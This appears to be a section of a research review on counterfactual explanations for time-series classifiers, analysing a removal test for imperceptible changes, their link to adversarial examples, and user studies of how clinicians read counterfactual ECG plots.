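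Kan and colleagues do not specify whether they excluded failed attempts when they calculated Sens. Including them would have improved SETS's rank, while excluding them would mean that its rank on some datasets is based on only a handful of counterfactuals. This doubt doesn't apply to the nearest unlike neighbour or CoMTE, which always produced valid counterfactuals in the multichannel comparison. It also doesn't weaken the findings on the poor performers, because TSEvo's counterfactuals were always valid and any failures of Wachter's search would have made that search look better than it was.

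Kan and colleagues still suggest using Wachter's search and TSEvo, but on data with fewer points and with care about invisible changes. Counterfactuals that stay close to the original can help locate the decision boundary and may expose spurious features that a classifier has learned. For explanations that people should interpret, Kan and colleagues lean towards Native Guide on single-channel data and CoMTE on multichannel data.

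### Limits of the test

The result depends on the threshold, even for the same counterfactual and classifier. In the worked example, the small changes are 0.125% of the range, so Sens is 1 at any threshold above that. At 0.1%, all 150 changes count as visible, so the test restores nothing and Sens is 0.

Raising the threshold can also turn a failure into a pass. Suppose the original again scores −1.0. One large change adds 1.10, a change of 0.02 at another point subtracts 0.20, and many changes of 0.005 add 0.15 in total, so the counterfactual scores +0.05. Removing only the changes of 0.005 lowers the score to −0.10, and the counterfactual fails. With a higher threshold that also removes the change of 0.02, the score is +0.10, and it passes. An evolutionary search could leave such a score-lowering change in place because it mutates values at random.

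| Threshold | Changes that the test removes | Score of x′ | Sens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (0.004) | none | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.25% (0.01) | those of 0.005 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 1% (0.04) | those of 0.005 and the one of 0.02 | +0.10 | 0 |

It would be more informative to run the test at many thresholds and report the smallest one at which the class reverts. Readers could compare that number with the size of the plot in front of them. Each additional threshold requires one classification.

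The test can also give the wrong result when the threshold doesn't match what people can see. A counterfactual could pass even if it depends entirely on changes that a steep slope hides. In a recording whose channels have very different scales, the test may restore a channel even though its changes are obvious when it is plotted in its own panel. Sens could then be 1 although the plot shows every change that matters.

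Another weakness is that Sens is either 0 or 1. In the worked example, the invisible changes supply 0.37 of the total gain of 1.07, or 35%, and the counterfactual fails. Suppose instead that the visible changes add 1.01 and the invisible ones 0.89. The visible-only version scores +0.01, so the counterfactual passes, even though the invisible changes supply 47% of the gain. Reporting the scores of x, x′ and x̂ would show how much the invisible changes contribute and how close the result is to the boundary.

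The visible-only version may also be unlike any real recording. For example, a search might add a smooth bump that fades out at both ends. The ends fall below the threshold, so the test removes them and leaves a small step on each side. A step of less than 0.25% of the range is too small to see, but it might affect a network that responds to differences between neighbouring values. The class could then revert because of these steps, rather than because the classifier depended on the faded ends.

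This limits what one can infer from Sens = 1. It always shows that the classifier assigns different classes to two curves that differ by less than the threshold at every point, which is enough reason to distrust the plot, but it does not prove that the search exploited the invisible changes. One could check by calculating the plausibility of x′ as well as x̂. If x′ lies much farther from the training data than x̂, the cut itself may have caused the class change.

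A counterfactual can pass this test and still be a poor explanation. If a search replaces all 150 values with clearly different ones, Sens is 0 because there are no invisible changes to remove, but a reader still can't tell which of the 150 changes mattered. The nearest unlike neighbour can therefore do well on Sens and be hard to learn from.

### Use of the test since 2024

Searches of recent preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies or criticises Sens. Studies that introduce new methods still use other measures. *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method, CONFETTI, with CoMTE, SETS and TSEvo on seven multichannel datasets. None of its eight measures involves removing changes.

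The test would help with one of their results. They define sparsity as the share of values that stay exactly the same. TSEvo scored 0.01, so it changed about 99% of the values on average, while CONFETTI scored between 0.81 and 0.88, depending on its settings and the classifier. These scores don't measure how many of TSEvo's changes are too small to see or whether the predictions depend on them.

*Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026) also measures sparsity as the share of unchanged values and has no removal test. Its validity rule is stricter, requiring the classifier to give the target class a probability of at least 0.8. A counterfactual that meets this rule can lose some of that probability before the class reverts, but only a removal test would show whether it stays in the target class without any of its invisible changes.

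Several of these studies use the word "sensitivity" with a different meaning. In *ConceptCF* (2026), a method that builds counterfactuals from changes to concepts, the sensitivity analysis varies the weight of each objective from 0 to 1 and tracks the effect on confidence, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Paredes Cetina and colleagues similarly vary two settings of CONFETTI. Both analyses show how a method responds to its settings, whereas Sens concerns how the classifier responds to one particular counterfactual.

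Some existing checks come closer to this test. Schlegel and Seidl's library includes stability measures, which assess robustness to small perturbations of the input, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* adds random noise to counterfactuals. Neither removes the specific small changes that a search made.

Schlegel and Seidl also observe that many methods have reported success rates close to 100%, so validity rarely distinguishes between methods. The share of counterfactuals that remain valid without their invisible changes might distinguish between them better, and researchers who already calculate validity could report this share with little extra work.

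## Why search methods produce invisible changes that matter

The tiny changes that make a counterfactual fail the removal test come from how optimisers move through the input. The prediction depends on these changes because searches tend to stop just past the decision boundary, and because a long series has so many points that individually negligible effects can add up to a large one.

### Why so many points change

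In theory, the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend should leave most of a series untouched. With a linear classifier, raising the score by 1 through point i alone takes a change of 1/|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the point's weight. This adds 1/(|wᵢ| · MADᵢ) to the distance. The total is smallest when the whole change goes into the point where |wᵢ| · MADᵢ is largest, so unless several points tie, the exact minimum differs from the original at a single point. With a squared distance, the first small movement at any point adds almost nothing to the total, so the exact minimum changes every point with a nonzero weight, in proportion to that weight.

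Kan and colleagues don't explain why the search behind the hand-movement plot still altered every value, but the way optimisers work may be the reason.

Gradient descent moves each value by a small step size times the slope of the objective. Suppose the step size is 0.001, the classifier term pushes one value upwards with a slope of 0.3, and the distance penalty pulls it back towards the original with a slope of 1. The pull is stronger, so the value is unchanged at the exact minimum. But the penalty's slope is undefined at the original value, and software usually sets it to zero there. The first step therefore raises the value by 0.0003. The penalty then pulls it down to −0.0004, and the next two steps take it up to 0.0009 and down to 0.0002. The value keeps moving around the original without settling on it. These changes are all too small to see in a series with a range of 4, where the threshold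 is 0.01.

An optimiser needs an explicit rule to produce exact zeros. One such rule is soft thresholding. After each step, it shrinks every change by the step size times the strength of the penalty, and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. Here that amount is 0.001, so the first change of 0.0003 would be set to zero immediately.

The Nelder–Mead procedure, which Kan and colleagues used for Wachter's search, spreads changes by replacing the worst of its trial points with that point's reflection through the average of the others. Suppose the trial points are the original and 150 copies, each with one value raised by 0.1, and the copy raised at step 50 is the worst. The average of the other 150 points is 0.1/150, or about 0.0007, above the original at every step except step 50. The reflection doubles this to about 0.0013 and lowers step 50 by 0.1. After a single replacement, the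 new trial point has one visible change and 149 invisible ones. The published plots look similar, with two visible changes and 148 invisible ones, but someone would have to trace the search to confirm the cause.

### How an evolutionary search leaves tiny differences

TSEvo can leave needless changes in place even though one of its objectives is to minimize the number of changed points. A change of a millionth adds as much to this count as one spanning the full height of the plot, and the search can lower the count only by restoring a value exactly, which random mutation almost never does. A candidate recovers an original value mainly by taking a window from another candidate that still has it.

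The mutations also create tiny changes. One kind adds Gaussian noise, and if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.01, about 8% of the altered values move too little to see. Another kind changes frequencies. Altering a single frequency adds a wave to the affected stretch, and the series barely changes where that wave is near zero. When TSEvo pastes in a stretch from a training series, some of the new values will nearly equal the ones they replace.

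Selection may then favour the tiny changes that matter. A candidate that loses a harmless change ranks better, because it has fewer changed points, a smaller total change and almost the same prediction, while one that loses an essential change drops out of the intended class. Over many generations, the search can therefore remove harmless changes but has to keep the essential ones. This might explain why TSEvo's invisible changes affect predictions despite its penalty on changed points, a result that surprised Kan and colleagues. The filtering can't be thorough, though, since TSEvo changed about 99% of the values in the comparison by Paredes Cetina and colleagues.

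### Stopping at the decision boundary

Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs. Under this definition, the counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, or as near to it as the search can get, because an input well past the boundary could move closer to the original and keep its new class.

How far a real method overshoots the boundary depends on the size of its last step. A gradient search moves in tiny steps and lands just past the boundary. CoMTE swaps whole channels, so one swap might take the score from 0.2 to 0.9, even if 0.5 would have been enough. The nearest unlike neighbour is a training example, reached without any steps, so its score is whatever the classifier gives it, which is often high.

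Margins are easier to compare in raw scores than in probabilities. In the worked example, the counterfactual scored +0.07. If a logistic function converts scores to probabilities, that is a probability of 0.517. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score of 1.39, and 0.99 to a score of 4.6.

A perfect search would make the problem worse. Suppose a search finds the closest valid counterfactual, measured by the sum of absolute changes or by straight-line distance, and some of its changes are invisible. Undoing them gives the visible-only version, which is closer to the original. This version must receive some other class, since otherwise it would be a closer valid counterfactual, so Sens is 1. For the same reason, undoing any one invisible change would lose the intended class. Real searches stop slightly past the optimum, so they can also leave changes that could be undone without changing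 the class.

### How tiny changes add up

For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly when invisible changes decide the class. Let the score be

g(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

with the intended class assigned when g is above 0. The margin is m = g(x̂). Let uᵢ be the change at point i if it is invisible, and 0 otherwise. The test subtracts these changes, so

g(x′) = m − C, where C = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ

C is the contribution of the invisible changes, and m is the counterfactual's margin. The counterfactual is sensitive exactly when C ≥ m, because that is when the visible-only version loses the intended class.

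Every invisible change is smaller than ε = τ · range(x), which limits the contribution:

|C| ≤ ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The sum runs over the points with invisible changes. If the margin is larger than this limit, the counterfactual passes the test whatever the search did. In the worked example, the weights of the 148 points add up to 74 and ε is 0.01, so invisible changes could have contributed up to 0.74. They contributed 0.37, and the margin was 0.07.

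The limit grows with the length of the series. If every weight is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, invisible changes can shift the score by at most 0.12 over the 24 points of a Chinatown series, 0.75 over the 150 points of GunPoint, and 2.5 over the 500 points of FordA, another dataset in the benchmark. An original that scores −1.0 would need some visible changes in the first two cases but none in the third. A classifier trained on longer series may have smaller weights, so the limit may grow more slowly in practice.

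The signs of the changes matter as much as their number. A search guided by the score tends to move each value in the direction that helps, so the effects add together. If the 148 changes in the worked example had random signs, most of their effects would cancel. The typical total would be √148 × 0.0025, or about 0.03, which is less than the margin and about a twelfth of the 0.37 reached when all the effects add together. Tiny differences between two real recordings are closer to having random signs, because nothing adjusted them to the classifier's weights. They probably lean somewhat in the helpful direction, since the copied recording belongs to the other class.

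### What changes for a neural network

For a network, g is the raw score of the intended class minus the highest raw score of any other class. The counterfactual is still sensitive exactly when g(x̂) − g(x′) reaches the margin, but this difference is no longer a sum of fixed weights times changes. The slopes of g replace the weights, and they vary with the input. The limit becomes ε times the largest sum of absolute slopes at any point on the straight line from x′ to x̂. Over such a short line the slopes often stay nearly constant, so the linear formula can be a good approximation, but the network's response may also change abruptly.

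The slopes at the original can therefore be misleading. Suppose a network responds to a small jump at step 35 only when the movement's falling edge comes earlier than usual. Raising step 35 by 0.005 does nothing in the original, but the same rise could add 0.2 to the score after a visible change to the falling edge. A developer who looked for influential points in the original would miss step 35.

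The limit also applies to the TSEvo counterfactual that depended on step 35 alone. If that series had a range of 4, the change was smaller than 0.01, so the slope at step 35 must have exceeded 100 times the margin somewhere between the two versions. The slope would have to be above 7, fourteen times the typical weight in the worked example, if the margin was 0.07, but only just over 0.1 if the margin was 0.001.

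### The conjecture about distance from the boundary

Kan and colleagues conjecture that methods that copy real data make fewer invisible changes and produce counterfactuals farther from the boundary. Both parts fit the inequality, because fewer invisible changes usually mean a smaller C and a greater distance usually means a larger m. But the conjecture leaves out the direction of the changes and the steepness of the classifier. Two methods with equally many invisible changes and equal margins could still differ in sensitivity if only one aligns its changes with the classifier's slopes.

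Kan and colleagues did not measure how far the counterfactuals lie from the boundary, so their explanation remains untested. Wachter's counterfactuals were often not classified as intended by a second network of the same design, which would be consistent with their lying only just past the boundary but could have other causes.

Researchers could test whether thin margins are the main cause of the sensitivity by recording the raw score of every counterfactual and comparing methods at equal margins. They could also rerun Wachter's search with a stopping score of 0.9. If the conjecture is right, most of the sensitivity should disappear. Native Guide would be a useful test because it copies real values but stops at the first stretch that changes the class, so it may combine few invisible changes with a thin margin.

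### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are altered inputs that fool a classifier but not a person. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) mentions a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle, and a handwritten 0 that was classified as a 5 after an attacker added scattered dots. Attackers find such inputs the way Wachter's search finds counterfactuals, by minimising the distance to the original input plus a penalty for missing the desired class.

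Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. In Freiesleben's summary, Goodfellow and colleagues attribute them to the linearity of many models, which fits the adding-up effect described above. Tanay and Griffin reply that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and point to decision boundaries tilted so that they pass close to real data. Ilyas and colleagues hold that classifiers pick up patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people don't use. On this view, an invisible change could carry real information about the class.

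### Are counterfactuals adversarial examples?

To illustrate the dispute, suppose a Gun-Draw recording has two counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to Point. In the first, the visible changes are a two-point zigzag, and a person would still call the movement Gun-Draw. In the second, the visible changes smooth out the movements at the holster, and a person would call it Point. Both also contain invisible changes, and the classifier assigns both to Gun-Draw again if those changes are removed.

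Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. They thought research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many variables. Also, in their view, altered images do not come from the space of real images, so they do not describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020) set out and reject both differences in *Semantics and explanation*.

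Neither difference settles the Gun-Draw case. A search can use the recommended distance and still make small changes to every variable, as the hand-movement plot shows. The two counterfactuals do differ in realism, since Kan and colleagues found no such zigzag in the training data for a similar example. But the smooth one could look entirely realistic and still depend on changes too small to see.

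Browne and Swift also object, citing work by Su and colleagues which showed that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier. Such a change is sparse and can be visible, but it explains nothing. They also cite researchers who printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier, which shows that these images are possible in the ordinary sense.

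Browne and Swift argue that the two kinds of input are formally equivalent, and that one of them is explanatory because the things that change in it have meaning. A higher income means something to an applicant, but the redness of one pixel does not help anyone understand why a classifier labeled an image as a building. They also count letters and waveform samples, like pixels, as raw data. If researchers could reliably interpret a network's internal units, a counterfactual explanation might instead be that the image would have been classified as a car if the unit for hubcaps had been more active. So far, some units appear to have a clear meaning, such as one that responds to sports balls, but another responds to cats, foxes and cars.

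On this view, the smooth Gun-Draw counterfactual explains something because its visible changes form a recognisable movement, while the zigzag and the invisible changes explain little. But the value at each step represents a hand position whether it changes visibly or not, so the view must also include the size and shape of a change, not just the variable it affects. Income is a meaningful variable too, yet hardly anyone would accept an extra £1 of it as the reason for a loan.

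### When the two searches give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the solutions mathematically. They used a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and a squared straight-line distance, and put λ on the distance instead of on the prediction term. They compared Wachter's search with two attacks. DeepFool repeatedly takes the shortest step to the boundary of a linear approximation, and the attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises distance plus c times a penalty that vanishes once the desired class wins. With a target score of s, the changes are:

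- Wachter's search: (s − f(x)) / (‖w‖² + λ) · w
- DeepFool: −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w
- Carlini and Wagner: c · w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. All three methods move the input in the same direction and differ only in how far they move it. They give the same result if the target is the boundary (s = 0), λ approaches 0, and c equals −f(x)/‖w‖². Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different condition, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), because they drop a factor of 1/λ in their derivation. With ‖w‖² = 2, their formula gives λ = 2, and the search would cover only half the distance to the target.

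They also derived upper limits on how far the solutions can lie apart. For Wachter's search and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the exact straight-line distance in the linear case is

|(s − f(x)) / (‖w‖² + λ) − c| · ‖w‖

The published limit is looser because it allows for directions in which neither method moves. As λ approaches 0, this limit grows without bound, even though the two solutions can coincide. Two other methods search in the compressed representation of a generative model. Their solutions differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two methods move in that representation and L is an upper bound on how much the model can magnify a movement.

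Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on three tables of personal data: Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (10,000 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 applicants). No measured distance exceeded its limit. They also ranked the features by how each method changed them and correlated the rankings, where 1 means identical order. The averages for the neural networks were:

| Attack | Wachter's search, COMPAS | Compressed search, COMPAS | Wachter's search, Adult | Compressed search, Adult |
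|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Methods of the same type agree closely. The values near 1.00 are unsurprising because the compressed search and the natural adversarial examples used the same generative model and objective.

The results are less informative about tiny changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues also counted how often two solutions matched, but their strictest criterion allowed a typical difference of 2% of a feature's range, eight times the threshold for a visible change in a plot. The equivalence also does not carry over to the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, the sum of absolute changes, because the exact solution for a linear classifier would then usually alter only one feature.

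For the Gun-Draw recording, a search using squared distance would produce a single pattern of changes, proportional to the slopes. The threshold would divide this pattern into a visible part at the steep points and an invisible part elsewhere. The mathematics gives no basis for calling one part an explanation and the other an attack.

### The true label

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same thing, because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. A classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples.

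His other distinction is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. Closeness matters for explanation because a looser search can include irrelevant changes. If an alternative loan application changes the applicant's gender along with something that matters, she may conclude that gender affected the decision even if it did not.

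Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images but less often for tables. Images have so many dimensions that the training data cover only a tiny part of the space, and real examples of different classes lie far apart. The classifier is therefore likely to be unreliable on the nearest input with another predicted class. Tables have fewer variables, with simpler relationships between them, and researchers often add constraints that keep the results realistic.

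By his criterion, the zigzag counterfactual is an adversarial example because a person would still call it Gun-Draw. The smooth one is not, because the classifier and the person both call it Point. Yet both counterfactuals fail the removal test. The true label and Sens cannot replace each other, because the label depends on what a person can see and Sens depends on what a person cannot see.

A person would give the visible-only version the same label as the counterfactual, so if Sens is 1, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. For the zigzag, it is wrong about the counterfactual. For the smooth movement, it is wrong about the visible-only version, which it labels Gun-Draw although it looks like Point. So for every sensitive counterfactual, if the curve has a true label, either the counterfactual or its visible-only version is an adversarial example.

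## What a reader wrongly concludes from the plot

A sensitive counterfactual is a problem because of what it leads people to believe. Kan and colleagues give the reason briefly when they introduce Sens, and it amounts to this argument:

1. The reader sees only the visible changes.
2. The reader takes them to be enough to flip the prediction.
3. For a sensitive counterfactual, they are not enough.
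4. So the reader forms a false belief about the classifier.

The removal test shows whether the visible changes are enough to change the prediction, and a threshold suited to the plot identifies which changes a reader can see. Neither shows whether readers believe the visible changes are enough, which Kan and colleagues assume without testing.

### A clinician reads a heartbeat trace

*ExECG* (2026), which presents a software framework for explaining classifiers of electrocardiograms (ECGs), includes a plot of the kind a clinician might see, with the original heartbeat in blue and the counterfactual in red. The classifier gives the original a probability of 0.0005 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the counterfactual a probability of 0.7712. The red line varies more from peak to peak than the blue line. This extra variation can't be attributed directly to atrial fibrillation,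 and it makes the plot harder to interpret.

Suppose this counterfactual is sensitive, and the probability falls to 0.30 without the invisible changes. The clinician sees only the two lines and concludes that the classifier reports atrial fibrillation when a trace looks like the red one. Later, a patient's trace shows the same irregular beats, and the classifier reports a normal rhythm. This result seems to rule out the disease because the clinician believes such beats would have triggered the diagnosis, but those beats alone are not enough to trigger it.

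A hospital could make a similar mistake before it buys the software. According to *ExECG*, one purpose of these plots is to help check whether a model relies on clinically meaningful patterns. If the red line looks like textbook atrial fibrillation, the classifier passes that check even if its output also depended on changes too small for any cardiologist to see.

Schlegel and Seidl worry that users will disregard a counterfactual that is too complex or unrealistic, or lose trust in the system. When a sensitive counterfactual has two simple visible changes, the clinician may instead trust it too much, because nothing in the plot gives a reason to doubt it.

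The clinician could come away with any of three false beliefs, and the value of Sens has a different bearing on each.

| Belief | If Sens = 1 | If Sens = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The visible changes are enough | False | True for this recording |
| The rest of the series is irrelevant | False | Unknown |
| Tiny changes never alter the class | False near the counterfactual | Unknown |

### The belief that the visible changes are enough

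One defense of the plot is that the counterfactual is literally true, since the classifier does label the exact values of the red line as atrial fibrillation. This defense works for anyone who uses the values themselves, such as an engineer who stores the counterfactual and classifies it again after every software update. It also works for someone who only wants to know how far the recording lies from another class.

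A clinician can't infer the classification from the plot, because many different series would produce the same red line, including the one with only the visible changes, and the classifier does not assign them all to the same class. The counterfactual explanation is true of one exact set of values, but a person looking at the plot can only form a belief about the curve.

The reply is weakest for someone who wants to act on the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* distinguishes explaining a prediction from recommending how to change it. One of its examples is an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes understand how their behaviour affects their blood glucose. Suppose such an app showed a patient a glucose curve that a classifier rates as safe, with a lower peak after lunch. The patient could lower the peak by eating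 fewer carbohydrates at lunch, but couldn't shift every other reading of the day by a tenth of a percent. At best, the patient would achieve the visible-only version, which the classifier doesn't rate as safe if the counterfactual is sensitive.

A better defence is that the visible changes may still account for most of the change in the classifier's score. If a logistic function converts the ECG classifier's scores to probabilities, the original trace has a score of −7.6 and the counterfactual has a score of +1.2, a gain of 8.8. The visible-only version has a probability of 0.30, which corresponds to a score of −0.8. The visible changes supply 6.8 of the 8.8, or 77%, although the counterfactual is still sensitive to the minor changes. A cardiologist who asks which part of the trace the classifier mainly responded to would get a roughly correct answer from the plot. Kan and colleagues call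 a counterfactual "totally uninterpretable" if its minor changes affect the prediction, which is too strong for a case like this.

But the cardiologist can't tell from the plot that the visible changes supplied 77% of the shift in score. The plot would look the same if they had supplied 10% and the invisible changes the rest. So the defence works only for a reader who also knows the scores, and only for the question of what contributed most. To predict the classifier's next decision, a reader needs to know whether the visible changes alone would be enough, and here they would not be, because they move the score only 77% of the way.

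Readers can also wrongly treat one plot as a general rule. In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) extended the CoMTE method and applied it to ECGs with 12 leads (recording channels). Their version flips a prediction by copying a few segments, 2.93 on average, from a real recording of the target class. For healthy recordings that the classifier had mistaken for diseased ones, they found the segments that corrected one error and made the same changes in other recordings with the same error. This corrected between 43% and 58% of them, depending on the disease. Because they copied the segments in full, including the smallest differences, the result shows that a change that is enough for one recording can fail for many similar ones even with its invisible part intact.

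### The belief that the rest of the series is irrelevant

Where the blue and red lines coincide, the clinician is likely to assume that nothing important changed. If Sens is 1, this is wrong, because the classifier's output depended on at least some of the changes hidden there.

Even a counterfactual that passes the removal test doesn't show that its changes are the only ones that could alter the prediction. Kan and colleagues show several counterfactuals for the same day of pedestrian counts in Melbourne's Chinatown. In the one from Wachter's search, the visible change is an abrupt rise at 7 p.m. The one from Native Guide replaces only the counts from midnight to 4 a.m. Someone who saw only the first plot might conclude that the classifier ignores the night hours, but changing those hours alone also flips the class.

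Developers who run the removal test have a good reason to generate counterfactuals that depend on hidden points. If they learn that a classifier of hand movements depends on a tiny change at step 35, they might find a fault in the recording equipment or a quirk of the training data. Developers who only look at the plot will miss this dependence, as any other reader would. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* makes the related point that a technique that is effective for debugging may mislead people in a system that gives them recommendations.

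#### Real patterns that nobody can see

The invisible changes could also reflect real differences between the classes that people can't see, in which case the classifier is right to use them. For example, in some patients the height of one wave of the ECG alternates from beat to beat by a few millionths of a volt. This is a sign of a possible dangerous rhythm, and cardiologists use software to detect it because it is too small to see on an ordinary trace.

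Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with images in 2019. They altered each training picture slightly until a network assigned it to another class, relabelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures far better than chance. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class. They call such patterns non-robust features, because they help to predict the label but a small alteration can reverse them.

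In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network but are useless for training a new network to classify real pictures. So some invisible changes carry real information about a class, while others exploit a quirk of one trained network.

Researchers could use the same experiment to test which kind a search produces in time series. They would have to train the new classifier on versions with only the invisible changes, labelled with the class of the counterfactual, because it could otherwise learn the class from the visible changes. If it then classified real recordings better than chance, the invisible changes would contain a real signal.

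If a real but invisible pattern decides the diagnosis, that would matter to a cardiologist looking for unknown signs of disease, and it would counter the objection that the classifier relies on noise. But the plot would still be misleading, because a clinician who credits the visible irregular beats would be wrong about what the classifier used and would miss the more interesting finding.

### The belief that tiny changes never alter the class

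A reader who concludes from the plot that the visible changes are enough to change the class is assuming that the classifier gives the same class to series that look the same. Few people would state this assumption, but without it they could learn little about the classifier from the red line. Sens = 1 shows that the assumption is false.

If a classifier's score changes gradually as the input changes, there are always nearly identical inputs on either side of the decision boundary. A search that stops just past the boundary tends to find them, even for a very good classifier, so the plot doesn't show that this classifier is unusually fragile.

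For the patient, it matters more whether tiny changes could alter the class of the original recording. In the ECG example, the original scores −7.6, so invisible changes would have to raise its score by 7.6 to change its class. In the supposed case, undoing the invisible changes lowered the counterfactual's score by only 2.1. If they had about the same effect on the original, they would not change the normal result, although some other set of tiny changes might do more. A clinician who heard only that the counterfactual was sensitive might distrust the normal result for no good reason.

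A developer can check this set of changes by classifying the version that contains only the invisible changes. Checking for other harmful sets would require searching for the worst possible tiny changes.

### Do readers make these inferences?

The most direct evidence comes from images. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people find out what a classifier uses. They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They built in two biases. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. Block shape was also related to leg position. Background colour was unrelated to the class.

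In the main study, 240 people recruited online each saw one kind of explanation, and the researchers analysed the answers of 192. One group saw rows of counterfactuals in which a picture changes gradually as the classifier's score moves from one animal towards the other. The baseline group saw unaltered pictures sorted by score. Another group saw pictures with highlighted regions representing concepts an algorithm had found inside the network. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier and explained their answers in writing.

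| Share of correct answers | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted pictures (71 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| Position of the legs | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |

The overall difference between these two groups was not significant, and the group that saw concepts did worse than random guessing. Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but made their answers about the background worse.

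The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour, according to a second network that Sixt and colleagues trained to measure such attributes. In their written answers, 29 participants said that they saw no change in the background and therefore considered it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change. Twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant, which accounts for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers in this group, and the other nine dismissed the change as too subtle to matter.

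The 29 people were right here. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's predictions, but in no consistent direction, so it counted as irrelevant. With a sensitive counterfactual, the same reasoning would have led them to the wrong answer. Nine people noticed a change but dismissed it, which suggests that readers may leave a small change out of their explanation even when they can see it.

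The study is less informative about whether readers think the visible changes are enough. After seeing many pictures, participants judged which attributes matter in general, but nobody asked them whether a particular change would flip a particular prediction. The pictures were also simple and artificial, and people may reason differently about line plots.

### How people make counterfactuals themselves

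People's expectations of counterfactuals may also show in the ones they make. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread. The students saw the correct digit and the network's answer for each image, then used a drawing tool to change the image so that the network would label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot, five more people edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as bicycles and pizzas. The researchers then ran four search methods, including Wachter's, on the same images.

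People changed the digits significantly more than three of the four methods did. The fourth, which generates a new image from a compressed representation, made changes about as large as people's or larger. The students who had to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still far more than Wachter's search. When a network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, whereas the search methods changed a few pixels too slightly to notice.

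People's edits also took the images well past the decision boundary. The network gave the edited digits an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for the counterfactuals from Wachter's search. To compare people with the methods, Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edited versions of an image into one. The combined image can't be farther from the original than the individual versions are on average, so combining them would, if anything, have understated how much people changed. But it may have inflated the probability by smoothing out individuals' odd edits.

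When people give a counterfactual, they tend to make a visible change that is enough by itself. Someone who expects a computer's counterfactual to work the same way will take the visible changes as the whole explanation. This supports the claim about readers only indirectly, since the students drew counterfactuals and did not interpret any. Their task may also have encouraged large edits, because a person already sees a misread 5 as a 5 and would naturally help the program by drawing a clearer one.

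### Ratings by doctors and other readers

In the *UniCoMTE* study, medical experts viewed plots with the original ECG in black and the counterfactual in red. They rated how much each explanation made the diagnostic criteria for the abnormal ECG more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average rating was 3.69, and only four plots received mostly negative ratings.

Three of those four explained a diagnosis of sinus bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat. One contained flat or distorted stretches, which the experts attributed to a poor recording or detached leads. They found the other two misleading because the heart rate was about 50 beats per minute in both lines, so the counterfactual had not corrected the abnormality. However, these two plots are revealing about the classifier, because they show that it dropped the diagnosis although the heart was beating as slowly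 as before. Li and colleagues trace many failures of this kind to inconsistent labels in the data.

The experts answered a medical question, so they could rate a plot highly even if it misrepresented the classifier. If a counterfactual showed a perfectly normal heartbeat but changed class only because of differences too small to see, the experts would still have had good reason to give it a 5.

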